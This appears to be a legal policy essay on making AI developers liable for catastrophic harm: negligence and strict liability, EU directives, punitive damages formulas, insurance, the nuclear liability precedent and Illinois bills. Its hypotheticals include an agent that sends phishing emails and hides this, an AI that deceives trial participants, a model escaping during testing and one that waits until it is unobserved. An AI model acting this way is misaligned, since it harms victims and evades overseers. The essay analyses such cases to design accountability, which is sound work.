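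In an example from Weil, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and hides what it is doing. The user was not careless, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable for an agent's conduct if a human would be liable for doing the same thing, and if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct.

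But that rule would not help the 200 families, because the attacker intended the harm. The CLAIM Act may not help them either if the model only gave advice and the attacker did everything else. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so fault would still matter. The Senate draft that Stan describes would write a duty of care into federal law, which would settle whether a duty exists but not the harder question of whether a developer breached it. Legislators are understandably responding to the rogue agents of 2026, but deliberate misuse is just as capable of causing a catastrophe.

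### The European Union's two directives

The European Union planned two laws to lighten the burden of proof but adopted only one. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The other law, the new Product Liability Directive of 2024, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Models released earlier stay under rules from 1985 unless a company later modifies them substantially.

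| | AI Liability Directive, as proposed | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault, under each country's own law | A defective product, with no need to prove fault |
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |
| Access to evidence | Courts could order disclosure about high-risk AI systems | Courts can order disclosure about any product if the claim is plausible |
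| If the defendant withholds evidence | The court presumes a breach of the duty of care | The court presumes a defect |
| Help with causation | A presumption that the fault led to the AI system's output, under certain conditions | A presumption of defect, causation or both, if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely |

Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. The new directive also defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or over the internet. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product.

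If the virus attack happened in France with a model released in 2027, the families could ask for the developer's test results once they had shown a plausible claim. The court could limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the results were too technical for the families to prove that the filter caused the deaths, they could ask the court to presume it, as long as they had shown that it was likely. Showing that it was likely should be easier than proving it, though how much easier depends on national courts. The attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the deaths.

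The families would still have to show that a law written mainly for faulty goods covers the attack. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, such use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". A developer would argue that using a product for mass murder is unreasonable. The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so developers could make the encyclopedia argument in Europe too.

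A developer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though individual countries may remove this defence. The defence would be hard to use in the virus case because the company's own testers found the danger. The directive does not cover companies' losses, or free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The withdrawn proposal would have let companies claim compensation too, but its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk AI systems. That category was defined by how a system is used, and might not have included a general-purpose chatbot.

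### Whether liability should be strict

The best argument for strict liability is that the victims were strangers to the developer. The 200 victims had no contract with it, could not have demanded a safer model and could hardly have protected themselves. The developer chose to release the model and earned money from it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that companies will do too much of a risky activity if others bear part of the harm. Negligence law corrects this only for the precautions that a court examines. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to consider whether to build a model at all, the question that Weil thinks negligence law leaves out.

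Removing the need to prove fault would also make cases simpler. Suppose the families have a 70% chance of winning each of four disputes: duty, breach, factual causation and the attacker's crime. If the disputes are independent, the families have about a 24% chance of winning the case. The Future of Life Institute's bill removes the disputes over duty and breach, which raises the chance to 49%. These odds are invented, but under the bill the families would still have to win the disputes over factual causation and the attacker's crime. For deaths like these, a European-style presumption of causation and a duty to keep records of conversations might help as much as removing proof of fault.

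Opponents can reply that strict liability weakens other people's reasons to be careful. The institute's bill exempts end users and businesses that deploy models from its rule. Other laws would still apply to them, but a business that used a poorly supervised model in a chemical plant would know that victims had an easier claim against the developer. The bill also doesn't reduce compensation for careless victims. If a power company ignored a known security flaw and an AI-assisted attack then shut down the grid, the developer might have to pay for damage that a routine update would have prevented. State rules on shared fault might fill this gap. A legislature could also amend the bill to reduce compensation for careless victims, which would not affect what the virus victims receive.

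Open weights are harder to deal with. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use them, take them back or force anyone to install a better filter. Under the model bill, it would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. Someone could strip out the safeguards the day after release, and the developer might owe billions four years later. Many companies would stop publishing their most capable models, which would hurt researchers and small businesses that depend on open models. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States could keep publishing with little fear of an American judgment.

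Supporters would answer that a company should be most careful before a release that nobody can reverse. That argument is persuasive when tests show that a model gives real help with a weapon, but much less so when the model looked harmless until somebody found a new way to use it. Courts have some room to distinguish these cases by interpreting the word "foreseeable", but doing so would bring back part of the argument over fault.

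People also disagree about whether building frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) compares it with blasting and storing explosives. But there are records of how often explosives go off by accident, and no such records for AI catastrophes. AI also brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, such as a cure that a customer's scientists discover with it. If a company has to pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Weil thinks this worry is overstated, because developers would still have very strong reasons to invest.

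The bill's threshold limits that cost, since developers would face strict liability only for catastrophes. It also creates an odd cutoff, because families would need to prove negligence or a defect after 99 deaths with no other catastrophic harm but not after 100. Lawyers would argue over whether the virus or an existing illness caused the 100th death. A lower threshold would leave out fewer families but would apply strict liability to more ordinary accidents. In those accidents, users and businesses can do more to prevent harm, and the argument for making the developer pay regardless of fault is weaker.

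## Harm too large for the developer to pay

Even if the 200 families from the virus attack won in court, they could collect only what the developer has. A large developer could pay the $2 billion they would be owed. If the outbreak killed 100,000 people, damages of $10 million each would come to $1 trillion, and most developers would go bankrupt. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, faced at least $40 trillion in potential claims when it went bankrupt. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* notes that people with injury claims rank behind creditors who hold collateral, so a developer that has borrowed against its chips and data centres may have much less left for victims than its size suggests.

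A developer that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it. One remedy is to charge the developer for the risk of a disaster when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Governments could also make developers buy insurance, or cap their liability in return for a guaranteed fund.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which equal the victim's loss, and can add punitive damages on top. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when a developer causes harm small enough for it to pay for, courts should add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same conduct might have caused.

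In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures others into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been sure beforehand that a system willing to deceive people would do nothing worse.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive award to each plaintiff, S:

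S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so N is $10 million. The release also creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 million accident, so CT is $20,000. If this is the only kind of accident, EP and EA are equal and cancel out. If the accident happens, the punitive award is $10 million × ($20 million / $20,000) = $10 billion, or 500 times the compensatory damages. The developer would pay this award in an average of one in a thousand such releases,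 so its expected payment per release is $10 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

Weil is not consistent about CT. The definition refers to expected harm, but Weil then says to estimate it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. If CT is actual harm, it is $20 million, the award is only $10 million, and the developer pays $10,000 on average, a thousandth of what it should. An example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) has the same problem. A hundred trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. That is the right amount only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance of that was 10%, the developer should pay ten times as much.

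The last part of the formula awards more punitive damages for the accidents that reveal the most about the danger. Suppose a model sometimes deceives people and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes, with equal expected damages from each. Precautions that halve the deception would also halve the risk of disaster, which gives an EP of 1. Precautions that halve the mistakes would reduce that risk by only 10%, which gives an EP of 0.2 and an average of 0.6 across the two. For the same loss, a victim of deception would therefore receive five times as much in punitive damages as a victim of an arithmetic mistake.

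The developer still has to be able to pay the award. With one kind of accident, the award is N divided by the chance of the accident. For the firm that can lose $100 billion and faces a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, N is $10 billion without precautions. Spending $3 billion on precautions would cut the chance of disaster to 0.4% and N to $4 billion.

| Chance of a smaller accident | Award without precautions | Expected payment without precautions | Expected payment with precautions | Does the firm take them? |
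|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $1 trillion, of which the firm can pay $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | No |

If smaller accidents are fairly likely, Weil's proposal gives the firm a reason to take precautions it would skip under ordinary liability. If smaller accidents are rare, the awards bankrupt the firm with or without the precautions, so it again has too little reason to take them.

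#### The Constitution and the courts

The US Supreme Court has already rejected an award of 500 times the plaintiff's loss. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it held that awarding $2 million in punitive damages to the buyer of a repainted car, who had lost $4,000, violated due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. At nine times the loss, the $20 million accident would support a punitive award of $180 million, less than 2% of what the formula requires.

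The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. It said that the potential harm in *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff, whereas the award Weil proposes is almost entirely for potential harm to other people.

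Weil replies that the Court is concerned with fair notice to defendants, and that a statute could provide it. That reply does not answer the objection from *Philip Morris*. Weil has also suggested that some of the money need not go to the plaintiff. A legislature could make the whole sum a penalty owed to the state, but the penalty would have to satisfy the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines.

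Ordinary tort law is another obstacle, because it reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this requirement but told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that courts were unlikely to agree. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape liability, but courts have not adopted their approach. Legislatures could change the rule, though Weil concedes that their tort reforms almost always limit liability.

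In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan suggests that recklessness may sometimes be easier to prove than Weil fears. A developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that it had no way to reduce the danger would "invite a punitive damages award". Easier proof could help in the worst cases, but it does not change the limits on the size of the award.

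State law may also undervalue the disaster. In almost every state, a wrongful death claim compensates survivors for their own losses, not for the dead person's loss of life. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil does not expect a court to go that far, but wants legislatures to count the value of each life to the person who lost it, at around the $10 million that federal agencies use.

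#### Whether jurors could estimate the odds

Jurors would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. In the $10 trillion example, estimating the chance at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million would raise the award from $10 billion to $100 billion.

Weil replies that jurors would decide what a reasonable developer should have thought about the risk of one system when it was released, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity. They would hear experts from both sides. Evaluators could help by testing the model and estimating, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model is capable of following it and the chance that it would do so. Adding up the expected harm from all the routes they tested would give a minimum for N. Weil adds that regulators have to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, before they have seen the system fail.

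Weil also argues that individual juries can make mistakes as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to the award they expect. This works less well when a developer cannot pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries award $1 billion and half award $19 billion. A developer with $10 billion pays only $5.5 billion on average, because it goes bankrupt after paying $10 billion of a $19 billion award.

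A formula fixed in advance would leave jurors less to decide. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that increases damages for each item an accident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers it arbitrary because it weights every item equally and many items are matters of degree. A legislature could write a better formula into law, but Weil does not think anyone yet knows enough to design one.

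#### Disasters that give no warning

The proposal depends on smaller accidents that reveal the danger, though Weil says these need not happen as long as developers think they are likely enough to be worth preventing. They might include a system's failed attempt to take control, or fraud by a system too short-sighted to hide it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like such an accident, since the company could have sued for the cost of dealing with it.

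The incidents of 2026 suggest that current models show warning signs. They are weaker evidence that a future model would do so if it could recognise when it would be caught and wait for a better opportunity. Weil accepts that if developers can be confident that they will have no such accidents, governments will need other tools.

A developer might also prevent the smaller accidents that warn of a disaster without making the disaster itself less likely. Weil acknowledges this risk in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and relies on the formula to counter it. If the risk of disaster stays the same, making accidents rarer does not reduce the expected punitive payment, because each award becomes larger. But this protection fails once the awards exceed what the developer can pay. If the firm with $100 billion reduced the chance of a smaller accident from 10% to 1%, its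 expected payment would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, even though the risk of disaster had not changed.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance, and still did so in a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026). The required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release the model unless it could find an affordable policy or show that it had enough capital of its own. This is close to licensing, except that the regulator decides how much cover the developer needs and an insurer decides whether to provide it.

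Insurance makes a developer pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. If an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance of paying out on a $20 billion policy, it will charge at least $200 million. An optimistic developer that puts the chance at 0.1% would value the same risk at only $20 million. The insurer can also offer a discount for precautions. If the precautions cut the chance from 1% to 0.4%, the premium could fall by $120 million.

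That discount would pay for a better filter, but not for the $3 billion of precautions in the $1 trillion example. The insurer can lose only $20 billion, so it has no more reason than the developer to worry about the other $980 billion.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, since somebody else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting their policyholders, pricing each one separately and refusing to cover careless ones. In Trout's analysis, whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard depends partly on how badly the market handles the risk without insurers. Companies already have commercial reasons to protect their own customers, so Trout thinks insurers can do the most good with rare disasters that hurt outsiders.

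Trout concluded, with some surprise, that developers' inability to pay was not the main problem for insurers to solve. Trout suspects that requiring developers to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash would do little to change how Sam Altman runs OpenAI or Elon Musk runs xAI. Other pressures seemed at least as important: the race for market share, founders' optimism, and the temptation to leave expensive safety research to competitors and copy the results. One company's accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation.

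There is some evidence that compulsory cover works. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or buy insurance against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records, and pollution problems fell sharply. But AI catastrophes, unlike the typical damage from drilling, are too large to insure and too rare for insurers to price.

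Insurers have also failed as private regulators. Trout cites research in which they helped clients hide damaging information or rewarded paperwork that made no one safer. They have more reason to reduce the danger itself when liability is clear and strict, because legal manoeuvres are then less likely to save them money. They also try harder to prevent harm when a single claim could be enormous, because they cannot learn from a series of small ones first.

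#### What insurers cover now

Insurers cover very little of the catastrophic risk from AI. Developers can buy policies for professional mistakes, injuries and cyber incidents. Trout reports that insurance brokers expected these policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, such as those from false information and copyright claims. But the policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer will pay for any one incident, however many people sue.

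Some insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI. In November 2025, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The *Financial Times* reported that month that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. In October, it had reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower.

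Other companies have started selling AI insurance, including Armilla AI, Testudo, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (where Trout works), and established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb. As of late 2025, their policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers. Trout sees little reason to make this kind of insurance compulsory, because companies are already buying it.

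A single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all the surplus capital available to American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion. The $20 billion in coverage that one company might be able to buy is small compared with the assets of the richest developers.

Trout would therefore require only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only for catastrophes. Ideally, they would buy it from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a financial interest in its competitors' safety and a vote on how the insurer inspects them. Trout would ban a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay with the developer.

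A mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone. But it would put a few competitors in charge of the standards they all have to meet. They might agree on lenient inspections, or on rules that keep out new companies. Trout compared how insurers had handled other catastrophic risks and found that they coped reasonably well with dangers they had identified but badly with those nobody had thought of.

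### Capped liability and the nuclear precedent

American nuclear power companies faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could ruin them. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added $500 million of government coverage and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Since 1975, reactor owners have gradually replaced the government's share by promising to pay for each other's accidents.

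| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought in advance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happens | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all covered reactors, including the one that failed | Up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments |
| Anything above the cap | Nobody is liable; Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

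With about 95 reactors, the first two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Congress renewed the system in 2024 for another 40 years.

The Act also channels claims to the plant's cover, which pays on behalf of anyone legally responsible, including the companies that designed or supplied the reactor, so victims do not have to work out which of them can pay. After an accident that regulators designate an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up the defence that it took reasonable care, which makes its liability effectively strict.

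Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators also remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would help the families in the virus case, because the attacker's crime would no longer be a complete defence for the developer.

No accident has produced claims near the system's limit. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. After the worse accident at Fukushima, the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation and decontamination would cost 13.5 trillion yen, then about $120 billion. A similarly costly accident in the United States would exceed the cap by more than $100 billion.

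#### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners pay nothing for the risk of harm above it. The subsidy's value is the chance of such an accident multiplied by the average harm above the cap, and nobody knows either number well. For an accident with $100 billion of uncovered harm, the subsidy would be worth $100,000 a year per reactor if the annual chance were one in a million, and $10 million if it were one in 10,000.

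Published estimates vary almost as much. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) calculated about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

Defenders reply that the government has not had to pay victims under the Act. They also argue that a bankrupt company would not have paid for the largest disasters anyway, while the Act guarantees at least $16 billion. The Act also makes companies pay for each other's accidents, which ordinary law would not do. The Supreme Court accepted part of this reasoning in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), when it upheld the cap partly because victims got an assured fund in return.

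These points are more persuasive about a small utility than about a company with hundreds of billions of dollars. A $16 billion cap on AI liability would protect the richest developers from claims they could easily pay.

#### Applying the model to AI

Weil thinks Price-Anderson is the wrong model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Nuclear liability is therefore needed mainly to compensate victims, while Weil wants AI developers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes themselves so that they have a reason to prevent them. A liability cap like Price-Anderson's removes that incentive for all harm above the cap.

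Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the less damaging release. A legal cap on liability has the same effect on a company rich enough to pay. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence in such cases because a careful company has some chance of owing nothing. Keeping strict liability with a cap would mean relying on safety rules to prevent the largest disasters, as the nuclear industry does.

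The shared layer is more promising. If five developers each had $20 billion of insurance and owed up to another $20 billion for a disaster at any of them, victims could collect $120 billion, with $20 billion coming from the responsible developer's insurance and $100 billion from the shared layer. A 1% chance of a disaster that large at one developer would cost each of the others $200 million in expected payments, which would give them a good reason to take an interest in its safety.

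Nuclear companies had shared liability for large accidents for four years before Three Mile Island but, as Trout notes, did little to police each other until after that accident. They then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members and now uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout argues that companies can easily ignore payments due only after a disaster, but not premiums. The institute also had the backing of a government regulator, and once forced out a company's chief executive by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

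The five developers would still not have to pay for $880 billion of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge developers a premium for risks that private insurers cannot cover, and spend the money on safety. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* similarly recommends using risk-based taxes alongside liability and regulation. At a 1% chance of disaster, the charge for the uncovered $880 billion would be $8.8 billion. The $3 billion of precautions would reduce that charge to about $3.5 billion, so the developer would take them.

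Weil doubts that such a charge would work for AI. A carbon tax is simple because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size can pose very different risks. Officials would have to estimate the danger of each model before its release, and a developer that disagreed with a multibillion-dollar bill would have a strong reason to challenge the estimate in court.

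## How disclosure and liability affect each other

Officials who want to charge a developer for the risks it creates and families who want to sue it over a disaster need much the same evidence, and most of it is in the developer's files. Disclosure laws make part of this evidence public. A legislature can also offer developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for publishing their safety practices or letting outsiders check them.

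### What a safety framework proves in court

In the virus case, the families have to name something that a careful company would have done differently. Suppose the developer promised in its framework not to release a model that scored above 50% on a virus test, then released one that scored 60%. The families can use that promise as evidence that a careful company would have waited. American courts usually let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but they don't treat those rules as the legal standard, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires.

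The disclosure statutes give a developer's broken promise more legal weight. Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own safety framework also violates the statute. California's evidence code presumes negligence when a defendant's violation of a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. New York courts can treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, while in Illinois it is only evidence of negligence. A developer would probably argue that the disclosure statutes exist to inform the public and do not set a standard of care. If a company promised only that senior staff would consider a safety test score, victims' families have no promise to enforce.

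A developer that kept the promises in its framework can use the framework in its defence, though a jury may still decide the promises were too weak. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost without one.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already have legal force. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a generative AI system that poses unacceptable risks. Many frontier laboratories did not appear to have such a plan in 2025, so they concluded that many AI companies were already in breach of a duty of care. That conclusion is too strong, because NIST lets users apply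 its framework as they see fit, and a plaintiff would still have to show that a plan would have prevented the harm. But a jury might well hold the lack of a plan against the company.

Records can also help prove causation. In aviation, software developers must document their work throughout the software's life so that auditors can trace how it was built. In medicine, a patient harmed after a doctor relied on an AI system often cannot tell whether the doctor or the system made the mistake. The frontier AI statutes could do more about this problem. They require developers to keep unredacted documents, which help show what a company knew and promised, but not users' conversations, which could show whether an attacker got the decisive advice from the model. A company must preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but the conversations may be gone by the time anyone connects an outbreak to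 a model.

### Whether victims can sue under the disclosure laws

Victims cannot sue merely because a developer broke a disclosure law. Under Illinois's SB 315, as in California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the Act does not create "a private right of action". But its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so the 200 families could still sue for negligence and use the developer's disclosures as evidence.

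California's unfair-competition law lets people who have lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another statute, even if that statute gives them no right to sue. They can get their money back or a court order against the practice, but not damages, so the law would do little for bereaved families.

SB 315 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests. Families could not use such a request to get them from the state, but the exemption does not make them privileged, so a court could still order the developer to hand over its copies. From 2028, developers must also publish a redacted version of their auditor's report, which has to describe and explain any material departure from the Act's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The published version could help families survive a motion to dismiss.

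### The Illinois dispute over SB 3444

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have given developers immunity from liability for "critical harms" if they published safety documents. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it as SB 3444 in February 2026. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

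A developer would not have been liable for such harms if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them, published a safety protocol, "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release", and published a transparency report when it released the model.

Under this bill, the 200 families would have had to prove recklessness, which roughly means that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The testers' findings would have helped them, but the developer could have answered that it built a filter because of those findings. Proving that a careful company would have built a better filter would no longer have been enough. If the attack had killed 99 people and injured nobody else, ordinary negligence law would have applied and the developer could have owed $990 million. With one more death, it could have owed nothing. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability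 bill also has a threshold of 100 deaths, but reaching it makes the developer easier to sue.

Developers would have given little in return for immunity. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, and companies could redact trade secrets and proprietary information. The bill required no audit. A developer had to follow its protocol only until release, so it could have promised to monitor users, stopped monitoring them the day after release and kept its immunity.

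Under the bill, a developer could also qualify for immunity by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. Compliance with SB 53 would probably have counted, so the largest developers could have gained immunity in Illinois with documents that California already required. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, regardless of whether the agency was satisfied with the results.

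OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. Its spokesperson said it supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was a slight exaggeration, since reckless developers would have remained liable. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind.

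Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reports. The Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question apparently did not mention what the companies would do in exchange, so the result is weaker evidence of how people would view an exemption that required more of companies.

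In May, OpenAI changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, according to a Transformer report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbour as an endorsement. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which made publishing the safety documents a condition of the immunity rather than a separate duty, so a developer that published nothing would have faced no penalty.

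OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which requires more disclosure than SB 3444 and gives no immunity. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both endorsements came before the legislature passed the bill that month. SB 3444 never got out of committee. Its deadline was extended three times before the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

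### Protection in exchange for an outside check

Under other proposals, developers would have to do more. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that met its certifier's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

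Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, because otherwise the provider of a general-purpose technology would have to pay for every harm people used it to cause. Liability normally depends on what a company could have foreseen, but Ball doubts that foreseeability would limit liability for AI, since people can use intelligence for any crime. Ball also criticises the cost of the tort system, in which about half of the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

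The comparison with a phone company is weak in the virus case. A phone company doesn't listen to calls, whereas the developer's filter examines each request, and the developer chose what to teach the model. Its testers had also found this danger, so foreseeability does set a limit here. Ball's point is stronger for misuse that no test had revealed. Ball also accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes during testing and defrauds people. The proposal would therefore leave OpenAI open to a claim over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, while SB 3444 could have protected a developer from liability for a much larger attack of the same kind.

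California State Senator Jerry McNerney turned a similar idea into a bill, SB 813. As first proposed in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers and given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Andrew Freedman of Fathom has suggested that other states could copy McNerney's voluntary review panels, according to the California State Senate's *In The News*. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit, when he wrote his proposal.

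US Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would offer developers immunity in exchange for disclosure, without requiring certification. It covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from claims over the AI's errors if it published a model card and its specification for how the model should behave, and told professionals about known limitations. Reckless developers would not be protected, and professionals would still be responsible for using the tool carefully. The Act would not apply to the virus attack, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client.

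| Proposal | What the developer gives | What it gains | Who bears the loss if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | A published protocol and report, which nobody checks | No liability for critical harms unless it was reckless or acted intentionally | The victims |
| Ball's proposal | Certification to a heightened standard | Protection from claims over customers' misuse | The victims, if the person who misused the model cannot pay |
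| California SB 813, as first proposed | Certification by a body that the attorney general designates | A defence against claims for injury and property damage | The victims, unless they can overcome the defence |
| RISE Act | A published model card and specification, with warnings to professionals | Immunity for errors in professional use | The client, or the professional if he or she was careless |

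In the virus case, a certifier's mistake under Ball's proposal could cost the families the whole $2 billion. The certifier would lose its reputation and perhaps its authorisation, but a small private body could not pay that much even if the law made it liable. Certifiers also have the same reason to be lenient as auditors hired by developers. Ball includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom" and argues that competition lets governments see which methods work. But competition may show within a year which certifiers are cheapest and quickest, whereas it may take decades for a catastrophe to expose bad certification.

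Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting the legal protection that certification gives developers. Courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let victims rebut this with evidence that the developer hid test results from the certifier. Developers could also finance a fund, like the vaccine programme, to compensate victims who lose their right to sue.

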